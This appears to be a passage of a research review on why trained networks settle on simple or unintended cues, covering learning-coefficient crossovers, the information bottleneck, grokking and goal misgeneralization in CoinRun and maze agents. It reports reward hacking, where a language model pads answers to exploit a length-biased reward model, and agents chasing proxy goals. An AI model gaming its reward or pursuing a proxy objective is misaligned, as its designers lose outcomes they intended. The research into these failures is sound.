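The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the volume of good parameter settings near a solution shrinks as the loss tolerance ε tightens. The volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's shrinks roughly as ε^λ. If there is one weight w and the loss is w², these settings span a width of 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. λ therefore works somewhat like a count of the parameters that matter, in which an ordinary parameter counts as a half.

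With n examples, differences in loss much smaller than 1/n are too slight for the data to reveal. The relevant volume is therefore roughly n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log n. This gives the second term of Watanabe's approximation for a region U:

−log Z(U) ≈ nℓ + λ log n

Z(U) is the region's posterior probability before we scale all the probabilities to add up to one, and ℓ is the loss per example at its best setting. A lower value on the right means a more probable region. If we compare a simple region with a more complex one that has a lower loss, the simple region is more probable as long as

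n / log n < Δλ / (−Δℓ)

where Δλ is the extra complexity of the complex solution and −Δℓ is the amount by which its loss is lower. If Δλ is 50 and −Δℓ is 0.01, the right-hand side is 5,000. With natural logarithms, the left-hand side reaches 5,000 at about 54,500 examples. At that point log n is about 10.9, so the extra complexity and the saving in loss both come to about 545. If Δλ were 100, the crossover would move to about 117,000 examples. This is slightly more than double, because log n has grown too.

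The two derivations are closely related. Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a two-part code whose length exceeds the ideal by λ log n, apart from smaller terms. A solution that occupies more volume has a shorter description because its parameters need less precision. The main difference from Marty and colleagues' formula is that the number of bits needed to state a rule can grow with the amount of data, because more data can justify specifying the parameters more precisely. In the example with Δλ = 50, each doubling of the data lengthens the complex solution's description by another 50 bits relative to the simpler one's.

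Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the inequality to a simple "misaligned" solution, which departs from what the designers want, and a complex aligned one. They show that training could favour the misaligned solution even if the aligned one had the lowest possible loss. With enough data, they add, training would favour the solution with the lowest loss. This could still go wrong, as in the watermark experiment, where the designers would not want the lowest-loss solution.

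The approximation is most reliable when n is large. It leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of the prior, which can change the result when there is little data.

### Transformers that switch solutions

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) looked for this crossover in transformers. Each training sequence contained 16 input-output pairs. Each input was a list of eight numbers, and its output was a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The weights, which the researchers call a task, stayed the same throughout a sequence, and the transformer had to infer them from the earlier pairs.

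The experiment trained a transformer on regression tasks drawn from a fixed list of M possibilities. The transformer could memorize the list and work out which task best matched each sequence, or it could estimate the weights afresh each time by ridge regression, a standard statistical method that also works for tasks outside the list. Memorization gives a lower training loss but fails on new tasks. At least when the list was long, ridge regression was the simpler solution as well as the one that generalized.

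The theory predicts different results for different values of M. A very short list is easy to memorize, and memorizing it gives a large advantage, so training should go straight to memorization. With a longer list, the transformer should learn ridge regression first and memorize later. With a very long list, memorization is complex and hardly more accurate, so the transformer should use ridge regression for a long time.

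Carroll and colleagues found this pattern in a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters. With 16 to 128 tasks, its loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again as it specialized. The loss began to rise after 2,570 training steps with 16 tasks and after 14,700 steps with 128. With 362 tasks or more, the transformer still behaved like ridge regression after 150,000 steps.

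They estimated each trained model's local learning coefficient by sampling weights close to the trained ones and recording the average rise in loss. Among models that memorized, the estimate rose with the number of tasks, M, and passed the estimate for ridge regression at roughly the point where transformers began to use ridge regression first. But it stopped rising once M exceeded 32, which they had not expected. They suggest that these models may have memorized the list of tasks only approximately.

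The theory also predicts that memorization should eventually win for any finite list of tasks, but it did not win for lists of more than 362. The transformer may have been too small, trained too briefly, or harder to change later in training. Slightly shorter lists were enough to prevent memorization in smaller transformers, which suggests that size plays some part. Carroll and colleagues also consider that gradient descent may not follow the Bayesian pattern, but reach no firm conclusion.

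Another possibility is that the crossover comes much later than the ideal formula suggests. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied transformers on three kinds of problem, including a version of the regression problem. They modelled the log-odds of memorization over the general solution as

γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − C

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is memorization's advantage in loss, and C is the penalty for memorization's extra complexity. C was calculated by compressing the code and data for each solution with ordinary lossless compression programs, then adjusting the compressed sizes with a constant β. The values of α, β and γ were chosen to match the transformers' behaviour.

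Because of the exponent 1 − α, evidence accumulates more slowly than training steps. Halving the advantage in loss would make the crossover come twice as late in an ideal compressor, and four times as late if α were 0.5. The advantage shrinks as the list of tasks grows, so the crossover could soon lie beyond any practical training run. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even with many tasks, their transformers kept moving slowly towards memorization. Such a delay could explain the threshold that Carroll and colleagues found, though nobody has shown that it does.

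With only three fitted constants, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the regression models' predictions. It also did well on training runs not used in the fitting. The main limitations are that Wurgaft and colleagues chose problems with only two serious candidate solutions, and that a file compressor only roughly measures how hard a solution is for a transformer to implement.

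In both studies the transformers received new sequences at every step, so more training also meant more data. But if the shop trains its assistant a hundred times on the same 10,000 messages, it adds training steps without adding evidence. The digit experiment tests the effect of data more directly, because Marty and colleagues varied the number of distinct images and trained each network until it stopped improving.

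Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, shows a similar progression. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to it by replacing the loss with regret, which is how far the system's average reward falls short of the best possible. The researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a square grid. In 40% of the training episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere.

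The mouse at first moved up or left at random. It then learned to head for the corner, picking up the cheese if it was on the way, and only later learned to go directly to the cheese. Across 25 training runs, the average local learning coefficient in these three stages was 28, 126 and 329, respectively. If the researchers had stopped training during the middle stage, the mouse's objective would have appeared to be reaching the corner. With some other settings, the mouse skipped the middle stage.

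### From ideal learners to gradient descent

An ideal compressor can choose the best rule from all the candidates, and the Bayesian posterior covers every parameter setting, but gradient descent moves in small steps from its current parameters. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that it may not find the most probable parameters, and Elliott and colleagues call the exact relationship between gradient descent and the posterior an open problem.

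Some evidence suggests the approximation is reasonable. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the probability that SGD reaches a given function with that function's posterior probability. The two correlated strongly across a range of networks and datasets, though there were smaller differences that depended on choices such as batch size. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue that late in training, SGD settles locally into a modified posterior that weights the data differently and accounts for which regions training can reach.

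*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) argues that training real networks probably doesn't sample solutions exactly from the posterior. A variant of SGD with carefully chosen noise would do so in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. Ordinary SGD would also take too long, and it departs from the posterior at small scales. The paper defends a weaker claim, which only requires the optimizer to sample low-loss parameter settings reasonably fairly.

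Researchers can test the role of gradient descent by removing it. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) describes a method called guess and check, which means drawing random weights until a network fits all the training examples. This is practical only for small datasets, because a random function has less than a one in a million chance of getting 20 yes-or-no answers right.

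Earlier experiments of this kind seemed to conflict. Some found that randomly chosen networks generalized poorly, while others supported the idea that good solutions occupy more volume. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the experiments had used datasets of different sizes. They studied sizes in between and found that the advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrinks as the dataset grows. This is a problem for the crossover argument because volume may predict the results of real training less well when data is scarce, which is also when the simpler solution is supposed to win.

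Gradient descent may also fail to reach a solution that the theory favours, or reach it only slowly, as with the short formula x₁x₂x₃. Prequential coding accounts for this better than the local learning coefficient because it measures how many examples the training procedure needs. But it measures each cue separately. When the cues appear together, a shortcut learned early can leave little loss to drive further learning, so the switch away from the shortcut may come later than predicted. The digit experiment showed no large delay of this kind.

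### Rules that overlap

Both derivations compare distinct solutions, and Marty and colleagues assume that each rule uses a separate set of cues. Their theory therefore predicts a sudden switch, but their networks changed gradually and used both sets of cues near the crossover. Wurgaft and colleagues instead treat the transformer's output as a weighted average of two solutions. The weights in this average still change quickly around the crossover, but the model doesn't have to switch solutions all at once.

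Real tasks often allow more gradual improvements. The refund assistant could keep checking for the word "broken" and learn other signs of a fault one by one. If each addition took 100 bits, one that saved 0.02 bits per message would be worth learning after 5,000 messages, while one that saved 0.001 bits per message would be worth learning only after 100,000 messages. There would be no single crossover between the word rule and the fault rule. An assistant trained on 12,500 messages might handle leaking kettles correctly but still refuse nearly everyone with a split seam.

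## What sets how much detail a system discards as it learns?

With more training messages, the refund assistant can learn about details as rare as split seams, as Marty and colleagues' theory predicts. Engineers also affect what a network ignores when they choose its size, its training time and any penalty on its weights. The information bottleneck defines an ideal tradeoff between keeping and discarding detail, which makes it easier to see what these choices do.

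### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 2000. It concerns the encoder, which is the rule that turns each input into an internal representation. The best encoder is the one that minimizes

I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

X is the input, such as a customer's message, and Z is the system's representation of it. Y is what the system has to predict, such as the clerk's decision. I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. So I(X;Z) is how much the representation retains about the message, and I(Y;Z) is how much it reveals about the decision. β sets how many bits about the message are worth keeping for each bit about the decision.

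When β is 0, only the first term counts, so the best representation is the same for every message and retains nothing. Retaining nothing is still optimal for any β up to 1, because Z comes entirely from X, so each bit it contains about the decision requires at least one bit about the message. As β rises further, more details become worth keeping. When β is very large, the best representation retains everything in the message that helps predict the decision, but it can still leave out the greeting.

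### A rare exception

Suppose that in 1% of the messages that contain "broken", the customer admits to having dropped the item. The clerk refused to pay in three out of four of these cases, but always paid in the other 99%.

One encoder records whether the message contains an admission. The answer is nearly always no, so recording it takes far less than one bit per message on average:

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.081 bits

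The gain is the amount by which recording admissions reduces uncertainty about the clerk's decision. The clerk refused 0.75% of these messages, so without a record of admissions the uncertainty is 0.064 bits per message. If the encoder records admissions, uncertainty remains only for the 1% of messages that contain one, and it averages 0.008 bits over all messages. The gain is therefore about 0.056 bits per message.

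Another encoder ignores admissions, so it scores zero. The encoder that records them does better only if its score, 0.081 − 0.056β, is below zero, which requires β to be above about 1.45. A third encoder, which records admissions imprecisely, can beat both when β is slightly below 1.45.

| Messages with an admission | Clerk refuses these | Cost (bits) | Gain (bits) | β must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
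| 1% | Always | 0.081 | 0.081 | 1.00 |
| 1% | Three times in four | 0.081 | 0.056 | 1.45 |
| 1% | Half the time | 0.081 | 0.035 | 2.28 |
| 0.1% | Three times in four | 0.011 | 0.008 | 1.42 |

Making the exception ten times rarer hardly changes the threshold, because the information needed to represent it and the gain from doing so shrink together. Making it less reliable changes the threshold much more. Rarity matters more when the length of the rule is counted, since a rule about admissions takes the same number of bits to state however rarely it applies. A 100-bit rule saves as many bits as it takes to state after about 1,800 messages if 1% contain an admission, and after about 12,400 if 0.1% do. A network could therefore be able to represent a rare exception but have seen too few examples to learn it.

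### Penalties, noise and step size

In ordinary training nobody sets β, and the loss has no term for I(X;Z). Engineers influence compression indirectly, often through regularization, which means discouraging complex solutions during training. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, explain several methods with a simplified weight that can store

log₂(maximum size / precision) bits

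A weight with a maximum size of 1 and a precision of 0.01 can store about 6.6 bits. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduces the maximum size, and halving that size removes one bit. Random noise added to the weights during training makes the precision coarser, because the network cannot rely on differences smaller than the noise. Doubling the smallest usable difference also removes one bit. Engineers can also penalize a weight matrix's effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions it uses. Weight decay alone doesn't guarantee a simple network, because small weights can still store information in their later digits.

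A stronger penalty on squared weights can make a model rely more on a simple cue. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied linear regression on inputs with two parts, such as a boat and the blue background behind it. They measured reliance on the background by replacing the boat with an unrelated object and checking whether the prediction still followed the original label. With no penalty and more examples than input dimensions, average reliance was zero. Reliance grew as they raised the penalty, then fell once the penalty was strong enough to push all the model's outputs towards zero.

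Bombari and Mondelli also prove that, under certain conditions, the penalty that gives the lowest error on familiar data lies in the range where reliance on the background is still growing. An engineer who tunes the penalty in the usual way will therefore accept some of this reliance. Using the background adds little to the penalty because its pixels vary together in a few strong directions, so small weights are enough to pick it up. When they evened out this variation, reliance fell.

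In other experiments, penalties helped or affected both kinds of cue. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) tested methods that use masks to mark which parts of an image a network should ignore. It found that independence from misleading features was closely correlated with weight decay, and less closely with the share of images that had masks. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) reports that three common penalties often suppress the intended features along with the shortcuts. The effect of a penalty on weights depends on which cue needs the larger weights, not on which cue the designers intended.

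A network can become more compressible without relying more on simple cues. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters. They measured compressibility by removing between 10% and 90% of a network's units and recording how much accuracy remained. Across several architectures and image datasets, networks trained at higher learning rates kept more of their accuracy and relied less on misleading cues. Raising the learning rate worked at least as well overall as adjusting the other settings they tried, including batch size and two weight penalties.

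Their explanation begins with a network that has learned only the shortcut. Large steps quickly make its predictions more confident, including the wrong ones on the few examples that contradict the shortcut. Suppose these make up 2.5% of the examples in a task with two possible answers. If the network follows the shortcut with 90% confidence, they contribute about 36% of the total loss. At 99.9% confidence they contribute more than 99%, so training pushes the weights almost entirely away from the shortcut. This cannot happen if no training example contradicts the shortcut.

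There is less evidence on noise. DeMoss and colleagues combined it with weight decay and a penalty on effective rank, so their experiments don't isolate its effect. They measured the resulting networks' size and accuracy, but didn't test whether noise changes which of two cues a network relies on.

### Size, training time and pretraining

Adding parameters to a network can have some of the same effects as compressing harder, even though a larger network has more room for detail. Bombari and Mondelli analysed a model with far more parameters than examples and a first layer of fixed random weights. They prove that its predictions are nearly the same as those of linear regression with an extra penalty, even when the model has no explicit penalty. The size of the extra penalty depends on the activation function. With no explicit penalty, the model still relied on the misleading feature when it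 used tanh, but this reliance almost disappeared with a nearly linear function. An ordinary two-layer network trained without an explicit penalty on coloured digits, or on photographs of boats and trucks, also relied on the misleading feature.

Short training tends to favour misleading cues that are frequent and strong, because gradient descent learns such patterns first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves this for a simplified model of training. But training for longer doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Teney and colleagues trained networks on competing cues, the networks eventually relied mainly on the simpler one.

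Pretraining changes how compressed a network's representations are when it starts learning a new task. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compared two networks as they learned to process time series, one starting from random weights and the other from a trained language model. In the randomly initialized network, the effective rank of the representations collapsed in every layer. The pretrained network's representations were already compressed, and their rank fell only moderately overall and rose somewhat in the middle layers. But its representations of text collapsed as it lost distinctions that mattered only for language.

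Pretraining may also make the intended cue easier to use. In an experiment with the bird photographs, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the bird itself had less effect on a network without pretraining than on a pretrained one. This fits the suggestion, but the evidence is weak because the researchers had also shrunk the birds by 40% to strengthen the shortcut.

### Adding a bottleneck on purpose

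Engineers can also add the information bottleneck directly to the loss. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) does this for reward models, which predict which of two responses people would prefer. Developers use these predictions to train language models by reinforcement learning. If a reward model has learned that longer responses tend to win, the language model can earn a high reward by padding its answers. This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting flaws in its measure of success.

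Miao and colleagues trained a reward model to keep as much information as possible about people's choices and as little as possible about the text. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, language models trained with it did better than those trained with a standard reward model. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model had unusual internal representations. Penalizing such responses improved the results further.

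A bottleneck can remove only information that doesn't help predict the training labels. If the people who compared responses favoured long ones, length would be worth keeping, and it takes few bits to represent. Likewise, a bottleneck in the refund assistant could discard the greeting but would keep the word "broken".

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) reaches a more favourable theoretical result, proving that for certain kinds of data, limiting the variety of a classifier's representations discourages it from using misleading features, while ordinary weight penalties can fail. The argument works when the intended features already determine the answer, so that a misleading feature adds bits without improving the predictions. The shop has nearly the opposite problem, because the misleading word takes fewer bits to represent than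 the intended features and predicts almost every decision.

### Compression during grokking

In some experiments, researchers can watch a network compress its solution. In grokking, a network fits all its training examples long before it does well on new ones. DeMoss and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic that wraps around at 113, using 20% or 30% of the possible sums. At each stage they rounded the weights and removed weak directions from the weight matrices, as long as the loss stayed within a fixed tolerance. They then measured the resulting size with an ordinary file compressor. This method is lossy compression, with the loss as the measure of distortion. Its estimates were 30 to 40 times tighter than those from compressing the weights directly.

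The compressed size grew while the networks memorized the training sums and fell as they began to solve new ones. Networks trained without regularization generally kept a large compressed size and never generalized. DeMoss and colleagues suggest that this change in complexity is the main mechanism behind grokking.

In Mehendale and Chopra's *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), however, compression was fastest after the networks had generalized. Their transformers memorized the training sums within 250 steps but took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% accuracy on new ones. The effective rank of one important weight matrix fell fastest about 900 steps after the networks reached that accuracy, whether they reached it early or late. This rank fell by about 60% in networks that generalized, compared with 15–23% in those that only memorized.

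Mehendale and Chopra also imposed low rank from the start, which should have helped if compression caused generalization. Capping the rank of that matrix never made generalization happen earlier on average. Capping the rank of the embedding, the layer that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, prevented generalization in 15 of 20 runs. Because a rank cap also changes how a network trains, they compared each capped network with a full-rank network built the same way.

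They conclude that compression is a sign of grokking rather than its cause. The evidence is strong for rank, but DeMoss and colleagues measured total compressed size, which can also fall when the weights need less precision. Nobody has intervened on total compressed size in the same way.

Mehendale and Chopra also trained a simpler network, and how compressed it appeared depended on how they measured error. Partway through training, they could delete about half of the 128 directions in its first layer with almost no loss of accuracy. But they had to keep about 122 to hold its outputs within 10% of their original values. As the outputs favored the correct answers more strongly over the alternatives, they could change more without altering any decision. This network also generalized without weight decay, and its rank began to fall only afterwards.

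### Compression in language models

Researchers have disagreed about whether networks need to compress to generalize. In 2015, Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky predicted that a network would first gain information about the correct outputs and then discard irrelevant information about the inputs. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks that classified handwritten digits. Andrew Saxe and colleagues then found that the second phase can depend on the activation function. With tanh, for example, large values end up too close together for a coarse measurement to distinguish. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues found that networks can generalize without compressing.

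Conklin and colleagues looked for the two phases in OLMo2, a family of language models whose developers publish copies saved during training. They treated the tokens a model has read as X and the tokens that follow as Y. They estimated I(X;Z) by measuring how much less the model's representations varied among occurrences of the same token or short sequence than they varied overall. They estimated I(Y;Z) the same way.

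The 7-billion-parameter model first gained information about both the inputs and the outputs. As its loss began to level off, it slowly discarded information about the inputs. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but then drifted away from optimal compression. Conklin and colleagues conclude that models below 7 billion parameters struggle to compress.

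The Pythia models complicate this conclusion. The version with 1.4 billion parameters compressed its representations, while the one with 6.9 billion was still expanding them late in training. Both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the small OLMo2 model. Compression may depend on a model's size relative to the amount of training data.

Results for small models depend on the measure used. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that the effective rank of the representations in OLMo and Pythia models collapsed at first, then expanded two- to threefold, and later contracted, even in models with fewer than a billion parameters. But a fall in effective rank doesn't mean that the model has discarded the weaker directions. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model scored 97%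 on a set of science questions, 96.6% with the ten strongest directions removed, and only 15.5% with those ten alone.

Further training can change which information is worth keeping. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin explains that training on human preferences changes the target Y from the next token to the responses people prefer. Further training may also increase or decrease the amount of compression. Li and colleagues found that training on example responses or preference pairs expanded the representations, while reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check contracted them and made the model's responses less varied.

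Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 open models on six benchmarks. Models that retained more information about the output for each bit about the input tended to score higher (correlation 0.52). Scores correlated more strongly (0.76) with preference information, which is how much a model's representations reveal about whether people preferred or rejected a response. This may be partly because people in the preference data often chose the more accurate response. Neither correlation shows that changing a model's representations would improve its scores.

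Most comparisons between models use single tokens, and the longest sequences were four tokens, because longer ones are too rare to measure reliably. Conklin and colleagues also couldn't calculate the true limit on compression for large vocabularies, so they used the looser limit I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z). A model could fall short of this limit even if no better encoder exists. Some four-token estimates exceeded the limit, which is impossible, so they must contain errors. Being "optimally compressed" in this sense doesn't show how much detail a model has discarded. A model can be close to the limit while retaining very little, because I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) can both be small.

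None of these methods measures objectives. Suppose one refund assistant represents each message only by whether it contains the word "broken", and another only by whether it describes a fault. If these agree on nearly every training message, I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) will be almost the same for both assistants, and the shop won't be able to tell from either number which assistant would refuse the customer with the split zip. Preference information has a similar limit, because a language model can represent the difference between responses that people like and dislike without using it to choose what to write.

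## Do image classifiers and game-playing agents settle for simpler cues?

The shop could find out which rule its refund assistant has learned by sending it messages that describe a fault without the word "broken", or use the word without describing a fault. Researchers test image classifiers and game-playing agents in a similar way. They train a system on data in which two cues agree, then separate the cues and see which one the system follows. Systems have often followed a cue that their designers did not intend, but researchers have less often measured whether that cue was the simpler one.

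### Images with an easy half and a hard half

Image classifiers can pick up unintended cues, and Shah, Varma and colleagues treat several published cases as goal misgeneralization. Narla and colleagues' classifier for skin lesions was more likely to predict cancer when the photograph included a ruler. Zech and colleagues found that a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays predicted it more often for images from hospitals with sicker patients. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately chose wolf pictures that all had snow in them, and their classifier then used the snow to tell wolves from huskies. A ruler is probably easier to recognize than a tumour, but the difference is hard to quantify.

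Harshay Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built artificial data in which each cue's simplicity can be measured exactly. They called a cue simpler if a boundary with fewer straight pieces can separate the two categories. In one dataset, each example consists of 50 numbers, any one of which is enough to identify the category every time. The first number is positive for one category and negative for the other, so a single cut separates them. Each of the other 49 falls into one of five bands that alternate between the categories, so separating them takes four cuts.

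After training, the researchers shuffled the values of some cues among the test examples. The networks' score fell to 0.50, no better than chance, when the simple cue was shuffled, but stayed at a perfect 1.00 when all 49 complex cues were. A larger version with 249 complex cues gave the same result. The networks could have learned the complex cues, because they reached 100% accuracy when the simple cue was missing from the data.

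Shah, Tamuly and colleagues also tested four networks on real images, each with a handwritten digit stacked on a small photograph. One category combined a zero with a car, and the other combined a one with a truck. An ideal classifier would use both halves, but the apparent objective of all four networks was to tell zeros from ones. Scrambling the photographs did not change their outputs. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it was trained on the photographs alone. The ranking of the two cues was less exact here than in the artificial data, because the researchers treated the digits as simpler by analogy with that data.

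In these experiments both kinds of cue were reliable, so a network lost no accuracy by ignoring the complex one. The next experiment added noise to 10% of the simple cue's values, so that cue alone allowed at most 95% accuracy, while the complex cues, now with seven bands each, still allowed 100%. The networks scored about 95% on new examples, and scrambling the complex cues again made almost no difference. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

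The same networks scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training examples. They had apparently memorized most of the exceptions to the simple rule instead of learning a rule without exceptions. Marty and colleagues' formula would favour the complex cue given enough data, and their networks did switch from colour to shape in the coloured-digit experiment. The networks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias* had enough data to learn the complex cues when the simple one was absent. They most likely failed to learn them when it was present because learning the simple cue left too little loss to drive further learning. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues proved for an even simpler case that gradient descent barely changes the weights on the complex cue from their starting values.

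### Varying the network and the cue

The preference for the digit can depend on the network's activation function. In 2025, Teney and colleagues repeated the test with stacked images, using the activation functions from their automated search. Networks with ReLU again relied mostly on the digit, but the new functions could shift the preference towards either half of the image, at least for a time.

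The network's design also affects how much it relies on shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) added artificial shortcuts to four standard image datasets. Vision transformers relied on the shortcuts most, and convolutional networks, which scan small filters across the picture, relied on them least. Higher learning rates increased this reliance. Barsbey and colleagues found that higher learning rates reduced it, but their explanation requires some training examples that contradict the shortcut, and an artificial shortcut may have no exceptions. How far such comparisons apply to large models is unclear. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* points out that researchers had mostly applied measures of simplicity bias to small networks with few inputs.

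A network can also favor a cue because it is reliable, which is hard to separate from favoring it because it is simple. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* measured the "availability" of shortcuts, roughly how readily a network picks them up. A shortcut's availability rose when it agreed with the correct answer more often, even though the shortcut had not changed. The bird photographs also contained a second shortcut, because most of them showed land birds. The availability measure can miss a shortcut that a network learns after another one.

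Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, varied a cue's complexity and reliability separately. In the basic task, each example is a string of bits, and the answer depends on whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of ones. About half the positions matter, and the network has to discover which. There are 252 ways to choose half the positions in a 10-bit string and 184,756 in a 20-bit string, so lengthening the string makes the cue harder to learn. Flipping some of the answers makes the cue less reliable.

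Small transformers handled flipped answers well but struggled with long strings, even when the cue was perfectly reliable and there was plenty of data. Fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, showed the opposite pattern and improved steadily with more data. Paren concludes that transformers have the stronger simplicity bias. This comparison is less well controlled than the one between cues, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and only the transformers were trained with weight decay.

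More data sometimes made the transformers worse. In one comparison, Paren doubled the network's width and the number of training steps and raised the number of examples from 8,000 to 240,000, and accuracy fell. The larger dataset slowed learning so much that the transformers did not fit even their training examples in the time available. The effect was weaker when training time grew in proportion to the data. According to the crossover argument, more data favours a more complex solution, but in practice training must also last long enough to find it.

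### A coin, a piece of cheese and too many keys

An agent acts over many steps, so a misleading cue can shape a whole course of action. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of this. The researchers adapted Procgen, a set of simple video games that generate new levels automatically. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the enemies.

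The agent had trained on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was always in the same place relative to the end. Langosco and colleagues therefore trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. When they did this in just 2% of levels, agents missed the coin and ran to the end much less often, and larger shares reduced this further. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training algorithm. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

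Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it, so both teams also ran tests with an invisible coin. In Shah, Varma and colleagues' test, an agent trained only with the coin at the end scored nearly the same whether or not the coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often when it was visible, which suggests it still had some influence on them.

To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the agent's training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. A single training run had therefore produced two different proxies for the coin, moving right in the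 agent's actions and being near the wall in the critic's estimates.

In a second game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the mouse later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The agents did better as this region grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Varying the cheese's position in this way probably helps less than moving the coin because heading for the corner still brings the mouse close to the cheese.

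In a third game, the agent collected keys to open chests, and it earned a reward only for opening a chest. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

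### A yellow line or a yellow gem

In another maze test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. The agent seems to prefer colour over shape, and colour seems to be the simpler cue because the agent receives it directly from the pixels.

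Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a less general explanation. The game shrinks each picture from 512 to 64 pixels across before passing it to the agent, which made the lines invisible about half the time and the gems about a fifth of the time. The researchers built a simpler maze without this problem and trained more than 1,000 agents. Most of those trained on a yellow line still chose a yellow gem over a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

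Screens make yellow by combining red and green light, and the agent receives the red, green and blue parts of the picture as separate grids of numbers. It can therefore find a yellow line using only the red grid or only the green one. An agent that uses the green grid will also respond to a green line, and may then appear to be following shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by making agents choose between a red line and a green one, and the agents split roughly evenly. These choices accounted for 56% of the variation in how often the agents chose the gem over the red line.

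These agents differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting weights and training levels. Simplicity cannot explain why one agent used the red grid and another the green, because the two rules are equally long. A few agents had more unusual preferences. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

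In more recent experiments, agents tended to choose objects with the same shape as their target more than those with the same colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 12 agents to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, and another 96 to reach two kinds in succession. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the rest, so the agents' choices were fairly consistent. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature, and black had the weakest.

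The order of training also mattered. Agents still valued features of their first target after training on a second target that lacked them. If both targets were crosses, the agent valued crosses more and learned less about the second target's colour. Reversing the order could significantly change an agent's final preferences. A preference for the simplest goal that fits all the training data would not produce this result, because the data are the same in either order. But the effect was small overall. Brown and Young built a model to predict agents' preferences from their training, and a version that ignored order did almost as well.

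Only one agent was trained on each sequence of targets, and all the agents used the same type of convolutional network. The strength of each feature's influence on learning was also inferred from the agents' own choices. The results therefore show which features influenced the agents most, but they aren't independent evidence that those features were simpler.

### Trees, shields and a bad guide

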